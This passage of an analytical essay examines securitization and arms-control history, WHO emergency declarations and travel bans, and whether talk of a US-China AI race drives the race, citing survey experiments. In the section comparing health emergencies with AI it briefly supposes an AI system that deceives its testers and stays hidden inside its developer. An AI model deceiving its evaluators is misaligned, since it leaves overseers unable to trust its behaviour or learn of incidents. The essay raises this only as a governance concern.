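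The United States did destroy its stocks, and it did not restart its offensive programme when it began to suspect, correctly, that the Soviet Union was cheating by running one. It probably held back because American officials still saw little use for the weapons. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a country to give up a dangerous technology unilaterally, but few American officials think AI has little use.

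### Is it the language, the rivalry or the price?

Sears held that the prevailing account of the danger shapes what states do, but rivalry could produce both that account and the failure to disarm. Governments that already distrust each other would describe the danger as a threat to the nation and would also refuse to disarm, so changing their language would achieve little. Stalin's crash programme fits this explanation, since he didn't need a speech about national survival to start it.

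Biological weapons are a problem for both explanations. The superpowers agreed to ban them in 1972 despite an intense rivalry, so rivalry alone cannot explain why they sometimes cooperated. Sears would answer that great powers can reach a consensus on one danger while competing over everything else. They can, but this answer is circular if the treaty is the only evidence of consensus. To show that consensus caused the treaty, a historian would need evidence that leaders agreed about the danger before they knew what a treaty would require them to give up. Nixon's review suggests that he judged the danger and what he would have to give up at the same time.

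The ozone layer fits the cost explanation even better. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. American manufacturers disputed this for years. By 1986 the largest, DuPont, supported international limits and expected to sell substitutes, and White House economists calculated that preventing skin cancers was worth far more than the controls would cost. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a later fund helped poorer countries comply. No country gained military power from damaging the ozone layer.

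Great powers sometimes cooperate even when they must give up something they value, as the superpowers did in 1972 when they agreed to limit defences against ballistic missiles. Belfield cites the control of these defences as an excellent example of great-power consensus.

His example, which is not among Sears's ten, also shows how much the count depends on which cases are chosen. By the judgements above, four of the ten are successes and six are failures, but the cases are not independent, because four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. Adding a few cases, such as missile defence or chemical weapons, would noticeably change the ratio. The ten cases are useful for deciding what to look for, but they cannot separate the effect of language from those of rivalry, cost, industry and timing.

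Other scholars explain the failures without treating the nation's story as the main cause. Rabitz argues that cooperation on a new technology is very difficult because nobody knows what they would be giving up, and because technological capacity is unequally distributed, so some states have much more to lose. The difficulty shrinks as people learn more, but by then industries and institutions have grown up around the technology. Rendall finds the same pattern in the history of nuclear weapons. When the weapons were new, leaders did not agree that they were an existential threat. By the time many people did, the superpowers had built alliances and military strategies around them. However, Nixon closed a programme that was more than twenty-five years old, so a country can still give up an established technology if nobody important depends on it.

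*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) gives a more philosophical explanation. It argues that states assume the world will go on indefinitely, so anyone who warns that humanity's time may run out also questions the system of sovereign states. Policymakers defend that system by treating the danger as something the world can live with, as they did in the debates on atomic control in the 1940s and on climate from 1987 to 1992. The argument is hard to test, but it draws attention to how much a proposed remedy would change the state system. Baruch asked governments to let an international body own mines and factories on their territory, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention left that system as it was.

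Great powers might also fail to agree on AI because they worry about different things. In Guo and Zhang's account, American institutions treat AI threats as probabilities to manage through assessment and the market, while Chinese institutions treat them as challenges to social stability and national development. Even friendly governments with such different concerns could fail to agree on a treaty.

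If what a state must give up matters as much as these cases suggest, the table should list different AI capabilities separately. The ability to help amateurs make pathogens gives a nuclear-armed state almost no advantage, so Washington and Beijing might restrict it for the reasons that led Nixon to give up biological weapons. Superintelligence could bring power and wealth as well as danger, so a proposal to forgo it would face the same difficulties as Baruch's plan.

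### When protecting the nation protects others

The Non-Proliferation Treaty complicates Sears's contrast between nation and humanity. The United States and the Soviet Union both promoted it, largely because neither wanted more countries, especially West Germany, to have the bomb. Their national interests happened to coincide, and other countries benefited from the treaty.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make a similar argument about AI. A measure that a government adopts for its own security can also protect other states, and they give the examples of guarding model weights and screening DNA orders. Many companies make DNA to order, and a customer could use it to assemble a virus. If American suppliers check each order against known pathogens and verify who is buying, they make it harder for a terrorist to start an epidemic. Because an epidemic would not stop at the American border, this screening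 also protects other countries, and China loses nothing by it.

Guarding weights is less purely protective, because it keeps a valuable model from China as well as from criminals, and the security it requires may hide accidents from outsiders. Restricting chip sales is less protective still, because it works by weakening the rival. All three are national-security measures, so the fact that a government has invoked national security is a poor guide to how its rival will respond. A better guide is whether the rival would be safer if the measure worked.

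Aschenbrenner uses the name "AGI realism" for the view that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead and that it must not mishandle the task. Critics distinguish national from international security and argue that a stronger America does not necessarily mean a safer world. Countries tend to band together against a state that becomes too powerful, and if the American lead were brief, Washington might have to rely on military threats to make others build AI safely. The critics also doubt how much a lead would achieve. The United States had an overwhelming technological advantage in Afghanistan and still withdrew in 2021, because it was fighting a limited war for which it would make only limited sacrifices.

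These critics still see a place for AI in security policy, but they want governments to specify which abilities and which ways of releasing them are dangerous. They think the reaction to DeepSeek's R1 focused too much on the company's nationality and too little on the risks of letting anyone download a powerful model. They also think export controls can coexist with joint governance if officials stop talking about dominance.

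The argument about Afghanistan is weaker than it looks, because governments that fear superintelligence are afraid of losing a war for survival, in which they would use every means they had. The advice to be specific is sounder, and the history of arms control supports it. The superpowers never reached a general agreement on security, but they agreed to limit certain missiles, stop certain kinds of nuclear test and ban biological weapons.

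### Who speaks for humanity?

This discussion has so far assumed that the world would be better off if concern for humanity prevailed over concern for the nation. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, are less sure. Corry distinguished risk framing from threat framing, and part of their objection is that people who study existential risk conflate the two. There will always be risks, even after a particular threat has passed, so if every risk justifies emergency powers, the emergency becomes permanent. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis as a warning that this leads to surveillance of the entire planet and policing of what people might do.

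Hobson and Corry also ask who gets to define humanity. Colonial powers often excluded people from it by calling them savages, and states have fought wars in the name of humanity and civilisation. The language of security developed largely in the institutions that the United States built from about 1940 to protect itself from enemies. Sears assumed that the logic of security would stay the same when applied to protecting the whole species. Hobson and Corry suspect that habits of dividing the world into "us" and "them" would carry over, and that a small security elite would end up pursuing the interests of the strongest states as if they were everyone's.

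Two of Sears's cases partly support them. Soviet officials saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to put their industry under a body in which America's friends had a majority. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear weapons to all its members except five, which made a vague promise to negotiate the removal of theirs. India has always refused to sign, arguing that the treaty discriminates.

But the world is also unequal without these agreements. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb in 1946 with or without a proposal to control it, and countries without nuclear weapons would suffer from a nuclear war they had no part in starting. Hobson and Corry's objection is a reason to examine who writes the rules and who can refuse them, but not a reason to have no rules.

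Sears came to share some of this worry. Belfield recounts a 2020 conversation in which Sears asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted that his own work had obscured differences between people. The question would apply to AI even if Washington and Beijing agreed on a pact. The pact could make superintelligence less likely to kill anyone, but it could also reserve the most powerful systems for the two governments, and most of the people they claimed to protect would have had no say in it.

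## Have international health emergencies brought cooperation or self-protection?

Nobody can yet declare an AI emergency on behalf of all countries, but the World Health Organization (WHO), a United Nations agency, can declare a health emergency, formally called a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Some governments have responded to these declarations by sending doctors and money to the affected countries, others by barring travellers from those countries, and a few have done both.

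A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. WHO's director-general decides whether an outbreak qualifies, with advice from a committee of experts. On 17 May 2026 the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared a PHEIC over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, two days before the committee met. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives his reasons. There was no approved vaccine or treatment for this kind of Ebola, and early tests suggested the outbreak was much larger than doctors had found. Two infected travellers had already reached Uganda's capital, and countries would need to work together to find out how far the virus had spread.

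The declaration has little legal force, because states need not follow the recommendations it allows the director-general to issue. They may impose stricter border measures if scientific evidence supports these and no milder measure would work as well, according to *Managing borders during public health emergencies of international concern*. A state that restricts traffic is supposed to send WHO its reasons within 48 hours, but ignoring the rules carries no clear penalty. The international law blog Völkerrechtsblog nevertheless describes the declarations as authoritative in practice, because governments refer to them when making their own plans.

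People who want an international alarm for AI sometimes take the PHEIC as a model. Buzan and Wæver observed that a speaker who claims to defend humanity has no world parliament to persuade. In health, states have partly solved this problem by agreeing in advance who may raise the alarm and on what grounds. If an international body authorized in this way warned about AI, the warning might also look less like an attempt to gain an advantage than if it came from the White House.

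### How WHO got its emergency powers

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen (2014), in *WHO decides on the exception?*, argue that these powers are a product of securitization. Under the old rules, WHO could act only on a short list of diseases, such as cholera and plague, and only after a government had reported an outbreak. Governments often left outbreaks unreported to protect their trade or reputation. From the mid-1990s WHO officials proposed rules that would cover any international health emergency, but the talks stalled because nobody could say in advance what an unknown disease would require.

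SARS, a deadly new form of pneumonia, ended the stalemate. It emerged in China in November 2002, and Chinese authorities at first denied the outbreak. WHO learned of it from other sources, and its director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, called SARS a "worldwide health threat". WHO publicly criticised China and warned travellers to avoid parts of China, Hong Kong and Canada, although no government had authorised it to issue such warnings. By May 2003 countries had contained the disease with fewer than 1,000 deaths, and governments gave WHO much of the credit. In 2005 governments wrote the powers WHO had improvised into new International Health Regulations.

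This meets the stricter standard for securitization, because the exceptional measures came first and then became permanent rules. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen warn of an "emergency trap", in which powers created for one emergency make it easier to declare the next. Their example is the 2009 swine flu, the first PHEIC. That May, WHO removed from its website the condition that a flu pandemic must cause enormous numbers of deaths and illness. In June it declared a pandemic, although the disease was no more severe than seasonal flu. Twenty-two European governments had agreed to buy vaccine if WHO declared a pandemic. The declaration directly triggered eleven of these agreements, and governments had to buy large amounts of vaccine that they never used. WHO kept the names of most of its expert advisers secret until August 2010, when it emerged that many had close ties to companies that had profited.

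Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen would therefore give one body the power to declare an emergency and another the power to decide on measures. But later outbreaks don't fit the trap very well. Guinea confirmed Ebola in March 2014, but WHO didn't declare an emergency until 8 August. According to *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization’s International Health Regulations (2005)*, reviewers later concluded that better preparation and a faster, more coordinated response might have prevented most of the 11,000 deaths. During a later Ebola outbreak, in Congo, WHO's committee advised against a declaration three times before supporting one in July 2019. In June its acting chair had said that a declaration would gain nothing and could potentially do a lot of harm, since other countries might restrict travel and trade. Officials with emergency powers may use them too rarely if they expect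 governments to overreact.

### Closed borders

The committee had good reason to worry. In 2014 WHO advised against general bans on travel from countries with Ebola. For *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (2016), Rhymer and Speare searched government and news websites in spring 2015 and found usable information on 187 states. Of these, 58 (31%) had exceeded or disregarded the advice. Forty-three refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola, and the other 15 imposed substantial restrictions, such as quarantine or a medical certificate.

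Some of these measures offered little protection. A certificate could not prove that a traveller was free of Ebola, because symptoms can take three weeks to appear and early tests can miss an infection. Iraq required certificates but exempted people with diplomatic passports. Ten of the 55 high-income countries also barred entry, including Australia and Canada. Romania was the only country in WHO's European region to do so.

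The restrictions also made the epidemic harder to fight. *Ebola*, a review of the response, reports that flights into Liberia fell from 27 a week to 6, which delayed medical supplies and experts. Governments were only partly to blame, because many airlines had suspended these flights themselves. A country that closes its border may still protect itself a little. The modelling study *Reduced Risk of Importing Ebola Virus Disease because of Travel Restrictions* reports such a benefit. If both effects are real, governments face something like the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which each is slightly safer with a ban but all are worse off if the epidemic lasts longer.

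Governments went much further during COVID-19. Grépin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The adoption of international travel measures during the first year*, counted 11,431 travel measures in 2020. About half of WHO's member states closed their borders completely at some point, although WHO had again advised against travel restrictions. Eaton and Humphreys (2020), in *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response*, describe how Seif Al-Abri, a senior health official in Oman, passed this advice to a government committee on 3 February. Half an hour after leaving the meeting, he learned that Oman would suspend flights to and from China.

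Many governments also tried to keep medical goods at home. By late April 2020, the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories with new export bans or limits, mostly on goods such as masks, medicines and ventilators. Germany stopped exports of protective equipment in early March, when Italy was asking its neighbours for help. Competition over vaccines lasted longer. Anthony So and Joshua Woo calculated that by mid-November 2020, before any large trial had led to an approval in the West, high-income countries with 14% of the world's people had reserved 51% of the doses on order. India, which was supposed to make many of the doses for poorer countries, held back exports in the spring of 2021 when its own cases surged.

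Countries also competed to have a vaccine first. In August 2020 Russia approved one, which it named Sputnik V, before testing it in large trials. The head of the state fund that paid for the vaccine called it a Sputnik moment. A danger to everyone had clearly led to a race, and Russia had cut short its safety checks, although published trial results later suggested that the vaccine worked. Overall, the competition probably saved lives, because a vaccine developed quickly in one country could be used in others. Most of the harm came from how governments shared out the doses.

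### Aid, and a resolution of the Security Council

The response to Ebola is also one of the best examples of security institutions helping countries cooperate. On 18 September 2014 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2177, which called the extent of the outbreak a threat to international peace and security. The Council had never said this about an epidemic. More than 130 countries co-sponsored the resolution, and a day later the General Assembly welcomed the UN's first emergency health mission. The United States sent nearly 3,000 soldiers to Liberia, where they built treatment centres and trained health workers. British soldiers did similar work in Sierra Leone, and Chinese army doctors ran a treatment centre in Liberia.

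Defence ministries were therefore heavily involved, as critics of securitization fear, but they did not treat each other as opponents. An army can be useful in an epidemic because it has aircraft, engineers and doctors, and none of the armies in West Africa was protecting its country from another state. Security language seems much less likely to cause competition when nobody can plausibly blame a rival for the danger. Even with Ebola, cooperation was limited. Resolution 2177 called on states to lift their general travel and border restrictions, but Australia, Chad and Rwanda, three of the fifteen countries that voted for it, were on Rhymer and Speare's list of those barring entry the following spring.

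COVID-19 led to a less successful joint effort. WHO and its partners set up COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines for rich and poor countries together, and hoped to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. It delivered about half that, because wealthy governments that had joined it were also buying directly from manufacturers.

### Was it the declaration or the disease?

These figures do not show that declarations caused the bans, because governments may have been reacting to the outbreaks themselves. Governments have long imposed excessive restrictions once an outbreak becomes public, but Worsnop (2017) argues in *Provoking Barriers* that a PHEIC strengthens this tendency as long as governments face no consequences for ignoring WHO's advice. Data from the 2014 epidemic support the argument. Declarations may have this effect because they put politicians under pressure to do something visible.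 Worsnop's *International Border Restrictions During COVID-19 as Global Health Security Theatre* uses "theatre" for such measures, which look protective but do little to stop a disease.

The order of events gives mixed support to this view.

| Emergency | WHO's declaration | Restrictions | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | Australia on 28 October, Canada on 31 October | First infections in the United States and Spain, in September and October |
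| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | Over 60% of WHO's members had travel measures before this date | Cases already in several countries |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | United States on 18 May, Rwanda on 22 May, Canada on 26 May | Uganda's first cases on 15 and 16 May |

In 2014 Australia and Canada acted nearly three months after the declaration but within weeks of the first infections outside Africa, which suggests that they were reacting to the disease rather than to the declaration. In 2020 most governments introduced travel measures before WHO declared an emergency. Taiwan took measures against travellers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day that China told WHO about a cluster of pneumonia cases. However, Grépin and colleagues count health screening as a travel measure, so many governments may only have been checking temperatures in January. Grépin and colleagues also cite evidence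 that the declaration, and WHO's later description of COVID-19 as a pandemic, prompted many countries to go further.

The 2026 travel restrictions are the best evidence for Worsnop's argument. Scientific American's *U.S. bans travel from three African countries as Ebola outbreak spreads* (2026) reports that the United States announced its restrictions the day after WHO's declaration, and the Sunday Times' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) attributes governments' new measures to WHO's decision. But the declaration came within two days of the news that Ebola had reached Uganda's capital, and at least six Americans were believed to have been exposed, so governments may have been reacting to the outbreak itself. Export bans are also hard to attribute to a declaration. India stopped exports of protective equipment on 31 January 2020, a day after WHO declared a PHEIC,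 but it had confirmed its first case on the day of the declaration.

The effect of a declaration is hard to separate from the effect of the disease, because WHO tends to declare emergencies over the most frightening outbreaks. South Korea's 2015 outbreak of MERS, another severe respiratory disease, allows a partial comparison. WHO decided not to declare an emergency, yet foreign visitors that June were still down by roughly two-fifths. In 2009, by contrast, WHO's use of the word "pandemic" triggered European vaccine contracts even though the flu was mild. A declaration probably has its clearest effect when governments have already tied some action to it. Otherwise, it seems to add something to the fear that the disease would have caused anyway.

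### Indonesia withholds its flu samples

The international health rules rest on a bargain, which *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* describes as reporting outbreaks early in return for limits on the damage to travel and trade. But countries that report a danger also give others something useful, and Indonesia objected to getting nothing back.

By early 2007 H5N1 bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in almost any other country. Scientists feared that the virus would begin to spread easily between people, so laboratories sent samples to WHO's flu network, which checked them for changes and helped companies prepare vaccines. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking permission. In a pandemic, rich countries would buy most of the vaccine and Indonesians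 might be unable to afford it. Her government stopped sending samples, apart from a few, and claimed ownership of viruses found on its territory.

Supari also suspected that the United States could use the samples to make biological weapons. Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, called this the nuttiest idea he had ever heard. There was no evidence for it, but the suspicion was easier to spread because Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had hosted a database of flu sequences. Her officials therefore came to see the samples as a possible weapon, as well as a warning to the world and a commercial asset.

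WHO's members settled the dispute in 2011, after four years. They agreed that companies using the flu network must help pay for it and promise to provide some of their vaccines or other products for countries in need. Indonesia's refusal left scientists with fewer samples of a dangerous virus, but it also won poorer countries a better deal than they had received by cooperating. Governments are more likely to share evidence of a danger if they expect to benefit from the protection that others develop with it.

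The agreement covers only pandemic flu. Countries adopted a broader pandemic agreement in May 2025 but left the rules on sharing other pathogens, and the benefits from them, for an annex. They were still negotiating the annex in July 2026, according to WHO (2026). Euronews' *WHO chief* (2026) reports that Tedros was still urging them to complete the treaty in November.

### South Africa reports Omicron

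Unlike Indonesia, which withheld information because it expected too little in return, South Africa shared information and suffered for it almost immediately. On 24 November 2021 it told WHO about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus with an unusual number of mutations. Scientists in South Africa and Botswana had found the variant by sequencing samples. The next evening Britain announced that it would suspend flights from South Africa and five nearby countries. WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November, and the United States and the European Union's members soon introduced their own travel restrictions.

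South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for its skill at detecting variants. Dutch scientists later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so it had reached Europe before the bans began. Tulio de Oliveira, one of the researchers who had identified the variant, warned that without flights South African laboratories could run short of the chemicals they needed to keep tracking it. COVID-19 had been a PHEIC for almost two years by then, so governments were responding to the report of the variant, not to a new declaration.

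Bans of this kind penalise the country with the best detection, which is not necessarily where a danger began. Tedros made the same point about Ebola in 2026, warning that travel bans could discourage transparent reporting (The Express Tribune's *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola* (2026)). In June he visited Uganda, which was reporting its cases openly, and asked other countries to reconsider their restrictions (allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026)). But Uganda had itself closed its border with Congo in late May, against WHO's advice (AJMC's *Uganda Closes Its High Traffic Border* (2026)).

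It is less certain that such penalties make countries hide outbreaks. South African scientists kept publishing data about Omicron, and Uganda kept reporting Ebola. Both may have expected other countries to find the disease soon anyway, and Uganda needed outside help. But nobody can count the outbreaks that governments conceal, and China's early silence about SARS shows that some try to conceal them.

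### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Viruses are hard to hide for long because travellers carry them abroad, where foreign laboratories can sequence them, as the Dutch did with Omicron. An AI system that deceives its testers may never leave the company that built it, so a rival government might not learn of the incident unless someone reported it. An AI alarm would therefore depend even more than WHO's on what a country expects to happen after it reports.

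WHO also has a clearer idea of what an emergency looks like, because its officials can count the sick and the dead, although they may count them late. By 24 November 2026 the Ebola epidemic in Congo had caused over 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). With AI, governments could reasonably disagree about whether a worrying test result with no victims was an emergency.

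The biggest difference between health emergencies and AI is that no state gains by having the worst outbreak. Congo's neighbours wanted to keep Ebola out, whereas other countries may want the most dangerous AI system. Indonesia's flu samples come closest to being both dangerous and wanted, but they were valuable mainly because they could help make a vaccine.

Self-protection therefore has different effects in health emergencies and in AI. A travel ban can damage an economy and delay aid, but it doesn't create a second dangerous virus. A government that tried to protect itself from a rival's AI by quickly building its own would add to the danger. Racing for a vaccine is more like racing to develop defences, such as better ways to find and repair software flaws, though these can also help attackers.

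## Does talk of a race cause the race or only report it?

American officials began to speak of racing China at about the time when AI was becoming worth racing for, so it is hard to tell whether the talk caused the competition or only reported it. Similarly, governments that closed their borders after a WHO declaration may have been reacting to the declaration or to the disease. On the rivalry view, talk of a race only describes a contest that two great powers would be in anyway. On the self-fulfilling view, the story of a race is partly false, but governments that believe it may make it true. The difference matters to anyone who wants to warn the world about dangerous AI, because if talk has no effect on competition, avoiding alarming words achieves nothing and may waste time.

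### The case that rivalry comes first

On the rivalry view, states compete over AI because it brings power. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that AI could greatly amplify a state's power and that this is why the United States, China and others keep investing more in it. A government that reasons this way would compete even if nobody talked of a race, once it noticed that AI can find flaws in a rival's networks or do the work of thousands of engineers, and that the rival has probably noticed too.

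Transformer reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognize the importance of artificial general intelligence sooner or later, and that he called for a trillion-dollar expansion of American computing and energy. If he is right, American silence would delay only the American effort.

Even silence can help start a race. In 1942, when nobody in Washington had publicly mentioned a race, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. His letter does not explain the programme by itself, because Soviet spies were also reporting on the Western work.

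American officials also seem to have believed in the AI race in private. According to Transformer, Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with President Biden's senior team "came back to China". Politicians have less reason to exaggerate a rivalry for votes when reporters cannot name them.

### The case that the story makes itself true

In a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cambridge AI risk researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of an actual race and of somebody winning it. They argued that talk alone could make it harder for countries to discuss the technology calmly and could encourage developers to cut corners on safety.

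Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, disputing the strong version of the story, in which China is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States and turn it into lasting dominance. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) objects that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win". He concluded that the story was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). That paper adds that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to once the story is widely accepted.

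Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* argues that the arms race story is told through securitization, because the people who tell it present foreign AI as a threat to the existence of the West and its values. Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar who criticised Amodei's essay, similarly argues that the language of a race is changing how officials, companies and the public in both countries understand their relationship.

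In the game described earlier, either view can be right. If the prize is large enough, states race whatever they expect of each other, but with a smaller prize, one state's false belief that its rival is racing can start a race that neither wanted. The dispute over whether talk of a race causes it is therefore partly about the size of the prize.

Talk of a race can also make winning look more valuable. According to Transformer, after the release of ChatGPT policymakers in Washington increasingly believed that artificial general intelligence was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give the first state to have it a "decisive strategic advantage". An official who accepts all of this will think that second place is worth nothing. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that being first would bring such an advantage. He argues that Chinese laboratories would probably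 follow closely behind American ones, and that the United States could not keep its monopoly on nuclear weapons either. He accepts that the two countries compete, but thinks the competition has no endpoint.

### What China's plans and spending show

Outsiders can partly check what the strong version of the story claims about China. In August 2025 China's cabinet published the AI+ Initiative, which Transformer describes as the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI. It never mentions artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. It aims to get AI into factories, hospitals and offices, so that the economy grows and an ageing population has enough workers. It targets more than 70% adoption of AI-equipped devices and software agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

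China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions general artificial intelligence but says only that the country will "explore development paths" for it. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that a country wants to spread widely rather than guard as it would a weapon. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Party had long focused on how AI could serve its economic, political and social goals within five years.

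Spending also suggests that China is not racing as hard as the United States, though the evidence is weaker than critics of the race story imply. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese company Zhipu AI has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI, but Zhipu is a small company. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years, and the state-owned Bank of China has promised a trillion yuan to the AI industry. These sums are well below the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are putting into data centres, but they are too large for a country that is not competing.

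It is also hard to tell whether China puts only modest effort into the largest models by choice or because it has too few advanced chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that a strategy of spreading AI suits a country with strong industries, plenty of specialised data and fewer advanced chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise attributes Chinese developers' different priorities partly to constraints on the industry. If American export controls caused the chip shortage, China's modest effort may show that the controls worked. A supporter of the rivalry view would expect China to spend much more on the largest models as soon as it had the chips.

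Some Chinese behaviour does look like racing. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build artificial general intelligence. China has also advised its leading AI specialists to avoid travelling to the United States, according to a Reuters report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. This advice suggests that the government worries about what they might reveal abroad and treats AI at least partly as a security matter.

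Published plans would not reveal a secret programme, just as Roosevelt's public budgets did not reveal the Manhattan Project. But a national project to build superintelligence would need a great many chips in a few places, which would be difficult to hide from satellites and chip suppliers. Transformer reports no concerted move by the Chinese government to pool the country's computing power.

Little had changed by the autumn of 2026, even after Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. In October, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concluded that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, at least publicly. It also found less secrecy and control of technology than in the nuclear arms race, and questioned whether the United States was racing consistently, since it had repeatedly loosened its own limits on chip sales. The paper relies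 partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not fully independent support for him.

This evidence makes a state-led Chinese push for superintelligence look unlikely so far. It is consistent with the more modest claim that China wants to lead the world in AI and stop depending on American chips. Ó hÉigeartaigh can accept that claim, but it gives Washington a reason to compete even if he is right about superintelligence.

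### Who gains from the story

American companies have used the prospect of losing to China to ask for money and to oppose regulation. Transformer gives these examples, among others.

| Who | Argument | What they sought or received |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, 2017 | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding (sought) |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook, 2018 | Limits on facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese companies | Freedom from such limits (sought) |
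| Scale AI | The country that brings new technology into warfare fastest wins | A $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022 |
| Palantir | Either America owns AI or China and Russia do | Defence contracts worth up to $10 billion |
| Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investors Andreessen Horowitz | Some policies would give China "global AI superiority" | Over $100 million to support candidates |

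Palantir's $10 billion is a maximum, so the company may receive much less. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI made his argument to a House subcommittee in 2023, the year after the Pentagon deal, so his speech cannot have won that deal. But he and others had been making similar arguments for years, and the Pentagon's annual request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

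Altman's claim is the most damaging example. An American official who investigated it concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", and no such Chinese project has come to light. By May 2025 Altman no longer had to persuade anyone in Washington that there was a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes a Senate hearing at which Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell both said America had to beat China, while Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

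The story may still be true even if the people telling it benefit from it. Physicists who wanted money for uranium research in 1939 were right that uranium could make a bomb, while the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles in the late 1950s, was wrong about how many the Soviet Union had. A speaker's interest is a good reason to look for evidence from other sources. In Altman's case, the official looked and found none.

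People who reject the race story have interests too. Chinese scholars and officials would like Washington to relax its export controls. The Transformer article's author co-wrote a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and the publication's main funder also financed two research organisations that, according to the article, helped shape Biden's China policy. The author discloses these ties, and they do not justify discounting the article more heavily than Palantir's claims.

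The motives of AI companies better explain why Americans hear so much about the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares these companies with earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats, had privileged information and stood to gain from competitive policies. Officials cannot easily check what a laboratory tells them about the next generation of models. But the talk of a race began as a response to China's 2017 plan for AI, which alarmed the United States. Companies amplified it later, when they began using the race as an argument against regulation.

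### What the experiments found

Documents and lobbying cannot show what would have happened without talk of a race. Researchers can test this experimentally, at least for ordinary people, by giving randomly chosen groups different things to read, but very few have done so for the AI race.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the best-known experiment and published it in 2019. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for them in June 2018, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Executive summary*. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning between the United States and China. About a quarter of them read nothing more, and each of the others read one further text:

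- A nationalist text said that the government should invest much more to stay ahead, and quoted a leaked memo about China's "21st Century Manhattan Project".
- A text on the risk of war warned that both countries might deploy military AI that they could not control, and quoted Elon Musk's view that competition for AI superiority was the likeliest cause of a third world war.
- A text on common humanity opened with the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking, who feared for civilisation and hoped that researchers could create AI "for the good of the world".

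Participants then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some advantages. The percentages of participants who agreed are from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*.

| Text | Participants | Invest more in military AI | Cooperate with China |
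|---|---|---|---|
| No further text | 510 | 49% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48% | 46% |
| Risk of war | 493 | 46% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 51% |

Most of these differences are too small to be meaningful. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports one exception, in which the text on the risk of war reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. That figure seems to describe a fall in the average score from roughly 0.6 to 0.4 on a scale from −2 to 2, so the effect is smaller than it sounds. The share who agreed fell by only three percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%.

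Even that effect may be partly due to chance. The text on common humanity contained the same warning about uncontrollable weapons and did not reduce support for military AI at all. Zhang and Dafoe also estimated six effects, one for each pairing of three texts with two statements. If none of the texts had any real effect and the six tests were independent, at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold about a quarter of the time.

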